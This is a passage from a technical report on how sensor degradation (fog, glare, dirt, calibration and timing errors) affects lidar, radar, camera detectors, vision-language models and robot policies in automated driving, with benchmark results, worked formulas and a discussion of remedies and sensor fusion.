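The last row is for maritime fog, with attenuation of more than 450 decibels per kilometre, as reported in *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), which includes a review of lidar in bad weather. The car in the running example needs 90 m to stop, so this lidar's range would be too short even in the thinnest fog in the table. International rules for automated lane keeping require a forward detection range longer than 90 m, which Ritter (2025), in *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse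 Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems*, gives as 110 m at 110 km/h and 150 m at 130 km/h.

Whether a shorter sensor range causes collisions depends on the vehicle's speed. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues limited a simulated lidar to various ranges while the vehicle drove at up to 80 km/h. The vehicle had no collisions at ranges of 45 m or more, but it collided in about two-thirds of the runs at 30 m and in all of them at 20 m. The team's safety formula assumes a half-second response and braking of at least 4.5 m/s², which would require about 66 m at 80 km/h, so the simulated vehicle must have braked harder than that minimum. A wet road would change all of these results.

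The reach in the table is also somewhat optimistic because it ignores the echo from the fog. Droplets close to the sensor reflect some of each pulse back. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) models the received power as the sum of the echoes from the object and the fog. If the fog's echo is stronger, the lidar reports a phantom point in front of the car and may not report the object at all.

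Most lidars report only the two or three strongest echoes in each direction and discard the rest of the signal. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi et al., 2026) measured how often an object's echo would be lost this way in fog. The team parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar in an outdoor car park and used a fog machine to put patches of fog in between. Their lidar recorded the whole signal, as 700 readings of one nanosecond each, so they could check what an ordinary lidar would have discarded. In thin fog, the object's echo was among the three strongest peaks for 87.1% of the laser directions that hit a vehicle. This fell to 65.8% in moderate fog and 34.9% in thick fog, where on average less than 40% of the object's clear-air signal remained. A lidar that kept only the strongest peak would have captured the object in 11.6% of directions in thick fog.

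Some of this loss is avoidable, since the information reached the detector before processing discarded it, but it is less clear how much. Ikeda and colleagues labeled the vehicle's known distance even where they found no peak there, so some of the missing echoes may have been too weak for any software to find. They have not yet published results for recovery methods. Keeping the whole signal also means storing about 143 million readings per frame instead of some 600,000 peaks. Their tests used artificial fog and vehicles at close range, and a car at 30 m/s covers 20 m in two-thirds of a second.

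In December 2024 a team from Mercedes-Benz and the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) tested sensors on pallets, tyres, mannequins and vehicles placed up to 190 m away in JARI's 200 m weather chamber. The chamber can produce fog with a visibility of 10 to 80 m, rain of 30 to 80 mm per hour and strong artificial sunlight. According to Ritter, lidar measured distances well in clear conditions but less well in bad weather because of false points, while ordinary cameras did well by day and worse at night. His slides also include an example in which neither a lidar nor a conventional camera could pick out pedestrians about 30 m away in fog. This is close to the 31 m in the table for 50 m visibility, though the agreement is partly luck, since the range depends on the lidar and on the pedestrians' clothing.

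Ritter recommends a gated camera, which flashes laser light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back. Most of the light scattered by nearby fog arrives too early to spoil the image. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) had already reported that a gated camera gave much better contrast than a standard one in a fog chamber. Ritter's results come from a project that developed such a camera, so independent tests at highway distances would be useful. A gated camera's light also passes through the fog twice, so exp(−2αR) still applies.

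Older tests also found that lidar performs worse in fog. *Automotive LiDAR performance verification in fog and rain* reported that target detection by two 905 nm lidars fell by 50% in the French Cerema fog chamber. The paper favoured 1,550 nm, a wavelength at which eye-safety rules permit stronger pulses. However, water absorbs more light at 1,550 nm, so a stronger pulse does not necessarily reach farther.

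### Snow, rain and bright reflectors

Snowflakes, raindrops and spray from other vehicles also return echoes. A program can remove many of these echoes because they are scattered and rarely stay in the same place from one scan to the next. Dense spray behind a lorry is harder to remove because it moves with the lorry and can look like a solid object.

TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* found in field tests that snowfall also made the returns from real objects weaker on average and more uniform. Dark objects are easier to miss when returns are weak, and uniform returns make it harder for software to recognise kinds of object by differences in strength, such as the strong reflection from a number plate.

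Rain chamber tests may not show how a lidar would perform in natural rain. *LIBRE* (2020) tested many lidars in the JARI chamber, and one of them detected "rain pillars", columns of water from the chamber's sprinklers. Such pillars can make a lidar look worse than it would be in natural rain, or better if a developer tunes the filter to remove them.

Bright objects can cause false points, or ghosts, even in clear weather. In lidars that use a lens and a grid of pixels like a camera's, light from a bright surface scatters inside the lens and lands on neighbouring pixels. Because this stray light has travelled to the bright surface and back, the ghosts appear at that surface's distance. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* uses this regularity to remove them. Its method predicts how much glare each echo should contain, then estimates how likely the echo is to also contain a real object. A weakly reflecting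 object at the same distance as a bright traffic sign would be the hardest case.

### Radar

Fog barely affects automotive radar. The radar's waves are about 4 mm long, fog droplets are roughly 0.001 to 0.04 mm across, and waves pass almost undisturbed around objects so much smaller than themselves. Panwar and colleagues therefore left fog out of their simulated radar data. Heavy rain has a larger effect because raindrops can be a millimetre or more across.

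A radar is weaker in other respects. Its beam spreads out on the way to the target, and the reflection spreads out again on the way back. Each spread weakens the signal with the square of the distance, which gives

P ∝ σ/R⁴

where P is the received power and σ, the radar cross-section, measures how strongly the object reflects. (A lidar beam is so narrow that all of it usually lands on the target, which is why its echo falls only with R².) An object at 90 m returns a sixteenth of the power it would return at 45 m. Equally, an object that reflects a sixteenth as strongly disappears at half the distance.

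Radar measures direction coarsely. The rotating research radar in *RadarSplat* (2025) can distinguish distances 6 cm apart, but its beam is 1.8° wide, which is 2.8 m at a distance of 90 m. A stopped vehicle and a metal post beside the lane can therefore merge into one reflection if they are equally far away. Some automotive radars do not measure height at all, so the echo from a bridge over the road can look like the echo from an obstacle on the road.

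For moving objects, the Doppler effect (the change in a wave's frequency caused by motion) makes up for much of this, because it directly measures speed towards or away from the radar. It helps little with a stopped vehicle. As *RadarTrack* (2025) explains, when the radar moves, every stationary object appears to approach at v cos θ, where v is the car's speed and θ is the angle between the object and the direction of travel. At 30 m/s, an object straight ahead approaches at 30 m/s and a signpost 5° to the side at 29.9 m/s. Most automotive radars can distinguish speeds about 0.25 m/s apart, according to *SAFERad* (2025). At a distance of 90 m, this puts every stationary object within about 11 m of the car's path into the same speed group as the stopped vehicle. A car ahead moving at 25 m/s approaches at only 5 m/s, which differs from that group's speed by 100 times the radar's resolution.

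Engineers often filter out stationary objects to prevent false braking. Suppose a motorway has ten signs, bridges and barrier posts per kilometre, and a system without the filter mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an obstacle. The car would brake hard for no reason about every 1,000 km, and the vehicle behind could hit it.

Ford used a filter of this kind in the cruise control behind BlueCruise, its hands-free driving system, which combines a camera with radar. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) states that the cruise control ignores reported stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more, because of possible false detections at long range. The car in the running example is above that threshold, at 67 mph.

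In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the systems braked. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that US accident investigators found that the drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to the crashes, and that Ford pointed out that the investigators had identified no equipment failure. Without an equipment failure, vehicle engineers would class the filter as a performance insufficiency. The filter may not fully explain the crashes, because a separate emergency braking function also did nothing, and NHTSA lists poor lighting as another limit of the system.

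Software removes filtered radar echoes and could restore them, unlike the detail lost in a saturated pixel. But restoring them would cause more false alarms. *SAFERad* measured this trade-off for another common filter, which discards weak reflections, by comparing false detections with missed objects at different thresholds. No threshold removes both kinds of error if the reflections from real objects and from noise overlap in strength.

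Radar also produces ghosts, which are false detections caused by reflections. In a tunnel, waves can bounce off the wall on their way to or from a vehicle, and the vehicle's mirror image then appears behind the wall in the radar data. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025) uses a geometric model of the tunnel to trace these reflections back to the vehicle that caused them, so the false points become useful. This works because a tunnel wall has a regular shape, whereas among parked lorries a program would first have to work out where the reflecting surfaces are.

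### Calibration and timing

A sensor measures directions relative to itself, so software needs to know exactly how the sensor is mounted. A 1° aiming error shifts the measured position of an object 100 m away by about 1.7 m. This is enough to make a vehicle in the middle of a 3.5 m lane appear to be at its edge, and the system may decide that the lane is free.

Vertical errors can matter even more for a single camera. Software can estimate an object's distance from where the object meets the road in the image. From a camera 1.4 m above a flat road, a point 90 m ahead lies only 0.89° below the horizon. If the camera points 0.1° above or below its assumed angle, the calculated distance becomes 81 m or 101 m, respectively. Braking tilts a car forward by more than 0.1°, so the software has to correct for tilt continuously.

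Timing errors shift the measured positions of objects. In a car travelling at 30 m/s, a 50 ms error shifts a stationary object by 1.5 m along the road, and an oncoming car at the same speed by 3 m. Such errors can occur even when the clock is accurate. A lidar that rotates ten times per second takes 100 ms per sweep, so at 30 m/s the first and last points of a scan are measured from positions 3 m apart.

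Software can correct most of this if each measurement has an accurate timestamp and the car's motion is known. A constant delay is easy to subtract once measured. An irregular delay without timestamps is worse, particularly for estimates of speed. If an object's measured position jumps by 1.5 m between two frames 0.1 seconds apart, the calculated speed is wrong by 15 m/s, and a stopped vehicle can appear to be driving at half the car's speed. A system that combines two sensors may also register one object as two when their measurements disagree by this much.

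Simulated data can hide timing and alignment errors. In *FogDrive*, each set of camera, lidar and radar frames comes from the same instant of the simulation, and the sensors' positions exactly match those used by the software. That suits a study of fog, but good results on such data do not show that a system can tolerate a bent sensor bracket or a late image.

### Dirt, wear and replaced parts

Mud, insects, salt and ice block part of a sensor's view or scatter light across the rest. A thin film that passes 70% of the light has little effect on a camera in ordinary daylight, but in low sun it adds glare by scattering sunlight across the image. A lidar's light crosses the film twice, which leaves 49% of it and reduces the lidar's range in clear air by 30%, from 200 m to 140 m. Software cannot restore the lost signal, so the cover has to be washed.

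A dirty cover can also make measurements less accurate. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues represented this by adding random noise to a simulated lidar's points. The vehicle behaved hazardously in every run once the noise density reached 0.75%, but collided only at the highest density, about 6%. A moderately dirty lidar may therefore cause odd behaviour, such as unnecessary braking, before it causes a collision, which gives an operator a reason to inspect it.

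Ice can build up on objects as well as on the sensor. TechWorks' *Evaluating the impact of temperature and ice accumulation for lidar* describes a cold-chamber test of whether ice on targets weakens their echoes and reduces the number of lidar points. The team ran the test because it was considering heating the targets on its test range. Objects on real roads are not heated, so a car left on the hard shoulder overnight can still be covered in ice when a sensor scans it.

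Wear degrades sensors more slowly and is harder to notice. Lasers lose power, covers become scratched or cloudy, and individual pixels fail. The range formulas suggest that a gradual loss of power is tolerable at first. If output drops by 20%, a lidar loses about 11% of its range in clear air and a radar about 5%. However, a car that had passed its tests by only a few metres would then fail them, even if none of its parts had failed. Researchers seem to have measured the effects of fog far more often than those of ageing, so it is hard to say how quickly sensors in ordinary use lose that much range.

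Vibration mostly affects where a sensor points. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues list potholes, gravel roads and incorrect calibration as possible causes of a misaligned lidar. Software can often detect a lasting shift by checking whether lane markings still converge where they should, or whether two sensors place the same lamp post in the same spot. If a loose mount moves with every bump, the software has no stable error to correct.

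Repairs can introduce new errors. A new windscreen may bend light slightly differently in front of the camera, a radar behind a repaired bumper has to transmit through whatever filler and paint the workshop used, and a replacement sensor may have a different bias voltage from the original. If a mechanic replaces a chipped windscreen and leaves the camera 0.1° off, the estimated position of a stopped vehicle can shift by about 10 m. A workshop can prevent most of these errors by recalibrating the sensors after the repair, if it knows the repair affected them.

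## How AI models respond to degraded sensor data

A neural network performs the same calculations on a degraded image as on a clear one. If glare hides a stopped vehicle, the camera still produces an image of the usual size, and the model computes an answer from it. That answer will be one of the model's usual outputs unless its developers included an output for "cannot tell" or a separate monitor rejects the image.

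### Why the answer is often confident

Many networks first compute a score for each possible answer and then turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_k))

where z_i is the score of answer i and k is the number of answers. Suppose a white patch of glare produces scores of 1 for "car", 0 for "lorry" and 4 for "empty road". Softmax then gives "empty road" a probability of 94%. If all three scores were 10 points lower, the result would be exactly the same, because only the differences between them count. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, so weak evidence for every answer cannot show up as a low number for every answer.

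A model's high confidence can be statistically correct even when its answer is wrong. Suppose 99% of the white patches in the training images had no vehicle behind them. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy should report "empty road" with 99% confidence for every such patch, including those that hide a vehicle. Better calibration does not help, because the pixels do not show whether a vehicle is there.

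Even this statistical justification does not apply to images unlike any in the training data. Training adjusts the scores only for the examples it uses, so an unfamiliar image can produce large differences between the scores by accident.

### Missed, invented and misplaced objects

An object detector proposes many boxes in an image, gives each a score and keeps those above a threshold. Poor data can make it miss a real object, report one that does not exist, or put a real one in the wrong place.

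When a model misses an object, its output looks the same as it would for an empty road. As with radar filters, lowering the threshold recovers some missed objects but lets through more false detections.

As well as causing needless braking, a false detection can remove a safeguard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception model checks for conditions such as clear lane markings. If it wrongly reports that they are present, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering. The paper's conventional fault analysis rated the possible injuries as severe but still put the function in the lowest class, which has no special safety requirements.

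Misjudging an object's distance can be nearly as dangerous as missing the object. Suppose blur makes the stopped vehicle look smaller, so the software places it 100 m away when it is 90 m away. The software plans to stop just short of 100 m, which after the half-second delay requires a deceleration of only 5.3 m/s². If the software never corrects the estimate, the car hits the vehicle at 10.3 m/s (37 km/h), although harder braking would have stopped it in time. The estimate usually improves as the car gets closer, but by then the car has less room to brake.

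### Mean corruption error and tests of 3D detectors

To measure robustness, researchers corrupt test images in controlled ways and count the errors. The standard measure comes from ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur, to a well-known collection of photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruption error of a model for corruption c is

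CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + … + A_5,c)

where E_s,c is the share of images the model misclassifies at severity s, and A_s,c is the same share for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

ResNet-50, a network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7%, meaning it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. But it was also more accurate on clean images, misclassifying 23.9% of them compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. A model can therefore have a low mCE because it is more accurate overall, without being any more robust to corruption.

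Driving detectors show the same pattern. RoboBEV, a benchmark from 2023, tests systems that work out the 3D positions of objects from six cameras around a car. Its main measure is the nuScenes detection score, which combines how reliably a detector finds objects with how accurately it reports properties such as their position, size and speed. These are the scores, out of 100, of two detectors from 2021 and 2022:

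| Condition | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 42.2 | 51.7 |
| Too bright | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| Fog | 39.1 | 40.7 |
| Coarser colours | 31.8 | 35.1 |
| Some cameras dead | 28.6 | 31.5 |
| Darkness | 27.9 | 25.2 |
| Motion blur | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Some frames lost | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| Snow | 19.1 | 18.6 |

BEVFormer outscores DETR3D by 9.5 points on clean images but by only 1.4 points on average over the eight corruptions, and it scores lower than DETR3D in darkness and snow. Under corruption, BEVFormer keeps 60% of its clean score, while DETR3D keeps 71%. A team that chose BEVFormer for its score on clean images would therefore gain much less than it expected on corrupted ones. Newer detectors score higher, but these results give no reason to assume that a gain in clear weather carries over to snow.

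Another 2023 benchmark, by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, covered 27 kinds of corruption and also included lidar. Motion-related corruptions, such as errors in correcting lidar points for the car's own movement, reduced performance the most. This fits the earlier calculation that a 50 ms timing error shifts a stationary object by 1.5 m.

Software added nearly all of these corruptions to clean recordings. The comparison is fair because the scene stays the same, but real snow also covers lane markings and changes the outlines of parked cars.

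### Errors that persist

These scores are averages over separate images or moments, whereas a car gets many looks at a stopped vehicle while approaching it. Suppose the detector processes ten images per second and misses the vehicle in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

If low sun hides the vehicle in every image of one approach in 1,000, the probability of ten misses in a row rises by a factor of ten million, to about 10⁻³.

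More generally, let g be the share of approaches with glare, p the miss rate per image without glare and q the miss rate with it. The probability of n misses in a row is

P = (1 − g)·pⁿ + g·qⁿ

Even if glare does not hide the vehicle completely, and q is 0.9 instead of 1, P is still about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. General improvements to the detector may also achieve little, because nearly all of P comes from the second term, which represents glare. Halving p, for example, makes a run of ten random misses about 1,000 times rarer but leaves P almost unchanged.

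The problem barely shows up in an average over single images. With the original figures, glare raises the overall miss rate from 10% to 10.09%, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. To reveal the problem, a test has to record how long misses last and under which conditions they occur.

Ten images at this rate take one second, in which the car travels 30 m. Even five missed images shorten the detection distance from 90 m to 75 m, which is enough for the 13.4 m/s collision calculated earlier. Tracking software can fill in a few missed detections from an object's earlier position and motion, but only if the detector has already found that object.

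Persistent errors can also affect many vehicles at once. On a stretch of motorway facing the setting sun, every car with the same camera and AI model may miss the same stopped vehicle.

In medicine, a change of scanner can make an AI system less accurate for all patients scanned on the new machine. In 2018, Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London described a system that reads 3D scans of the retina. One network maps the layers of tissue in the scan, and another uses the map to recommend how urgently the patient needs a specialist. The system's recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned on the type of scanner used for training, and for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned on another manufacturer's scanner.

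The new scans were sound, and experts could read them. After the team retrained only the first network with additional scans from the new machine, the error rate fell to 3.4%. Before the retraining, repeating a scan on the same machine would have helped little, much as taking another image with the same camera helps little in glare.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary text, and some developers want to use them to explain or plan a car's actions. These models can infer much of an answer from the wording of the question, which makes their responses to poor images harder to interpret.

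*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of about 20,500 questions and answers on driving scenes, and tested 12 models with clean images, 15 kinds of corruption and no usable image. On multiple-choice questions about what nearby objects were doing, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. People given clean images were right 93.3% of the time. Corruption made people much less accurate but hardly affected most of the models.

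A model that ignores the image cannot lose accuracy when the image gets worse, so without the black images as a control, GPT-4o might have seemed robust. The questions contained clues, such as which camera showed an object and where it was in the picture. Cars also go straight ahead most of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every type of corruption.

Some models did depend on the image. Without one, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for the largest version of Qwen2-VL, and from 55.0% to 34.5% for LLaVA-NeXT, close to the 33% expected from guessing. These drops make it hard to claim that vision-language models in general ignore images of the road.

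When Xie and colleagues asked questions that mentioned the corruption, several models began to reply that they could not determine the answer, which lowered LLaVA-NeXT's measured accuracy by about 20 points. Such replies might be an improvement on a real road, but the models rarely mentioned the corruption unless prompted.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation based on how these models learn. The benefit of looking at an image is limited to

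I(A; V | Q)

the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If most questions in the training data are easy to answer from their wording, a model that ignores images reaches almost the same training error as one that uses them. When an image is missing, the model fills it in from the question. More data of the same kind will not correct this. The force of the argument depends on the subject, though. Across the paper's ten subject areas, images raised accuracy by anything from 1 to 77 percentage points.

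Larger commercial models share the problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models with questions about images that had not been supplied. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed heart attacks or melanoma from nonexistent medical images. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, such a model may return a diagnosis instead of an error message. These models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

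Newer driving studies partly revise DriveBench's findings. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen et al., 2026) tested five models on images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstruction. On questions that required counting or locating objects, glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%, which shows that the model was using the image. On questions from French driving theory tests, where general knowledge helps, its accuracy hardly changed (55.8% without glare, 56.4% with it).

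Its confidence did not fall along with its accuracy. Mammen and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In the counting and locating test, glare raised this error from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus this error:

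| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 42.1% | 49.5 points | 91.6% |
| Glare | 29.5% | 63.4 points | 92.9% |

The model gave almost a third fewer correct answers, but its confidence apparently did not fall. A system that used this confidence to decide when to slow down would have had no warning.

*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) suggests that models may use the general layout of an image more than its details. Three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points of accuracy without an image but only 1 to 4 points when it was blurred, while a weaker model's accuracy stayed about the same across these conditions. A small loss under blur is harmless when a model only has to tell whether the road bends, but it matters when the model has to tell whether a dark shape 90 m away is a car.

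*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) measured how often six smaller open models changed their answers when clear scenes were altered to show fog, rain or snow. The share ranged from 13% to 39%, which is hard to interpret because some correct answers do not depend on the weather. On real scenes, all six models did better at night than on clear days, probably because "yes" is more often correct at night for questions such as whether to turn on the headlights. Moondream, the weakest model, scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% in clear daylight.

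Models also need to recognise when an otherwise good image doesn't contain the answer. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) asked models each question twice, once with enough camera views or frames to answer it and once without. Five models still answered between 30% and 71% of the questions when the evidence was missing. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of questions about motion correctly when it had enough evidence. But it almost never declined to answer after the researchers removed the frames that showed the movement, so it handled both versions correctly for only 1% of these questions.

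### Robot policies

A robot policy is a model that chooses a robot's movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for the robot's arm. A wrong movement changes the next image, so a small initial error can grow.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took simulated tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate and changed one aspect of the scene at a time. The ten models they tested included these three:

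| Success rate | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Different lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Noise or blur in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Camera moved or turned | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Different starting position of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

The three models perform almost equally well on the original tasks, but their success rates range from 4% to 60% when the camera is moved. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is only partly true. Some changes turned the camera by 2° to 10°, as a knock to its mount might, but others moved it by 15° to 75° around the scene or doubled its distance.

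Changes in lighting lower success rates less, largely because some robots have a second camera on the wrist. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. When every camera was black, success fell almost to zero, so these models needed images, unlike GPT-4o in the black-image test.

Several models coped with extra objects on the table but failed when the target was in a different place. This suggests that they had memorised where to reach and may not have learned to recognise the objects.

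Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once and found that its success rate was usually lower than the changes' separate effects would predict. For example, if a model succeeds 97% of the time normally, 86% in new lighting and 77% with image noise, independent effects would give a success rate of 0.86 × 0.77 / 0.97, or 68%, with both changes. Testing each condition separately can therefore overestimate how well a robot will work in a dim room with a dirty lens.

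Results from 2026 are better, but progress is uneven. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to the robot's current observations instead of in fixed room coordinates. It reports 98.3% success under changed lighting and 69.7% with a changed camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 96.2% from unfamiliar starting positions, up from 46.2% for the best model in the 2025 comparison. With a changed camera, it succeeds only 60.9% of the time, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, and scores 14.9 points below its best competitor.

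*StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports better robustness than earlier models after training only on the standard tasks, and attributes this to its strong underlying vision-language model. The 2025 warning about lighting now looks too pessimistic for the best policies, but the warning about cameras still applies. All these results come from simulation.

### Training on corrupted data

The most direct remedy is to include poor data in training. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting and other conditions, then continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. The model's success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera and from 78.6% to 89.3% with image noise. With a different starting position, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so varied training data does not help equally with every kind of change.

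The same automated process produced the changes in both the training data and the test data, so the test scenes were new but varied in the same ways as the training scenes. The 37-point gain for cameras was therefore measured under conditions the developers had anticipated.

Training on degraded data often helps much less with kinds of degradation that the developers did not anticipate. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained image classifiers on particular distortions. The networks became better than people at recognising images with those distortions but did very poorly with others. Training on images with scattered black and white pixels did not even prepare them for another kind of random noise that looks much the same to a person.

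Training on a broad mixture of image changes works better. AugMix, a method from 2020, combines simple operations such as rotating an image or reducing its number of colours, and excludes the corruptions used in the test. It lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) by about 12 points, though most of the errors remained.

Adding difficult data can also make a model worse under normal conditions. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares several ways of training the same kind of robot policy:

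| Training data | Standard camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Standard camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Mixed cameras | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Pairs of views of the same moment | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Pairs, plus a penalty for choosing different actions | 94.2% | 87.2% |

Training on a mix of images from different cameras lowers performance on the standard camera by 12 points. Showing the model the same moment from two viewpoints avoids that loss, presumably because the model can learn that the correct movement stays the same when the viewpoint changes. A developer of a driving model could similarly pair clear and foggy images of the same scene, but only if the vehicle in the scene is still visible in both. If the foggy image contains no trace of the vehicle, requiring the same answer for both images trains the model to guess.

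It is better to teach a model to decline when it lacks the evidence to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained two models to answer when they had enough evidence and abstain otherwise. The share of unsupported answers fell from 30.4% to 0.4% for Gemma-4-12B and from 50.7% to 1.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Both models also answered more of the supported questions correctly, so the improvement did not come from abstaining all the time. The test used new scenes but withheld evidence in the same ways as the training. It is not yet known whether these models would also abstain when given a saturated image.

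### Restoring images and adapting during use

Restoration is meant to improve the image before the model uses it. In the simulated fog tests described earlier, detectors trained on foggy images did better than detectors given dehazed ones. One likely reason is that restoration software is designed to make images look clear, and may smooth away faint details that a detector could have used.

A related method strengthens the parts of an image that the model weights most heavily. Mammen and colleagues tried it on their five models without retraining them. In glare, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the counting and locating questions by 5.4 points, less than half of the accuracy lost to glare. Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's driving model, gained about 7 points on the French theory questions, but it gained as much with clean images, so the method wasn't specifically correcting for the degradation. The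 method can also make an error worse by strengthening the wrong part of an image, and LLaVA-OneVision lost up to 4 points on the counting and locating questions.

Some models can also adapt while in use. Many image networks standardise the values inside each layer by calculating

(x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the values x during training. Fog shifts these values, so the stored μ and σ no longer fit. A system can recalculate them from recent images without knowing the correct answers. In 2020 Steffen Schneider and colleagues showed that this alone reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%. It works on corruptions that nobody included in training, which is its main advantage over training on corrupted data.

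This method works only if the recent images are representative of what the car will see next. After ten minutes on an empty motorway, the new averages reflect an empty motorway, and the car may then detect less in a crowded town than it would have with the old values. The averages also lag behind sudden changes, so they are out of date just after a car drives out of a tunnel into low sun. The method does not work for the many newer networks that standardise each image separately, because they store no such averages. Other methods adjust the model's weights during use, often by making its predictions more confident. If glare has already led the model to classify a stopped vehicle as empty road, this can reinforce the mistake.

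## Combining sensors and the dispute over camera-only driving

Most driverless cars carry several kinds of sensor, so that lidar or radar may still detect a stopped vehicle when low sun blinds the camera. Engineers combine the data from these sensors in a process called sensor fusion. Fusion can recover an object that one sensor has lost, but one sensor's error can also spoil good data from another.

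### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Early fusion combines the sensors' data before any model has interpreted them. For example, software can give each lidar point the colour of the camera pixel that lies in the same direction. Early fusion keeps everything the sensors recorded, but a small misalignment between them gives points at the edge of a vehicle the colour of the road behind it.

Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and merges the lists of detected objects. Engineers can see which sensor detected what, and a blinded camera does not affect the lidar's detector. However, each detector discards weak evidence before the software can combine it with evidence from other sensors. Suppose each detector reports a vehicle only if its data are at least 20 times as likely with a vehicle there as without one. If the camera and radar data are each 5 times as likely with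 a vehicle there, neither detector reports it, although the combined data are 25 times as likely if the two sources are independent.

In intermediate fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its data into features, which are arrays of numbers that describe patterns in the scene. Another network then detects objects from the combined features. According to *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), existing methods typically place camera and lidar features on a shared map of the surroundings seen from above, called the bird's-eye view. The detection network can combine weak evidence from both sensors. But it learns how much to rely on each sensor from examples, and if both sensors worked in every example, it has not been trained to handle a failure.

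### Weighting by inverse variance

When two sensors measure the same distance, with independent errors that average out to zero, the most accurate weighted average is

d = (d_1/σ_1² + d_2/σ_2²) / (1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2²)

where d_1 and d_2 are the measurements and σ_1 and σ_2 their typical errors (standard deviations). Each weight is the inverse of the variance σ², so a sensor with twice the typical error gets a quarter of the weight. The result is more accurate than either sensor alone.

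The formula depends on correct values of σ. Suppose the stopped vehicle is 90 m away and the radar measures this correctly, with a typical error of 1 m. Blur makes the camera software put the vehicle at 100 m. The combined estimate then depends on how much error the camera software admits to:

| Camera's stated error | Camera's weight | Combined distance | Stated error of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
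| 10 m | 1% | 90.1 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 m | 20% | 92 m | 0.9 m |
| 0.5 m | 80% | 98 m | 0.4 m |

In the last row, fusion turns a good radar measurement into a much worse estimate with a smaller stated error. A car that plans to stop just short of 98 m, and never corrects the estimate, hits the vehicle at about 9 m/s. With the radar alone, it would have stopped in time.

Software can detect a problem because the 10 m gap is about nine times the size expected from the two stated errors, but it cannot determine from the gap which sensor is wrong. A third sensor that also reports 90 m would help, as would a check that raises the camera's stated error when pixels are saturated.

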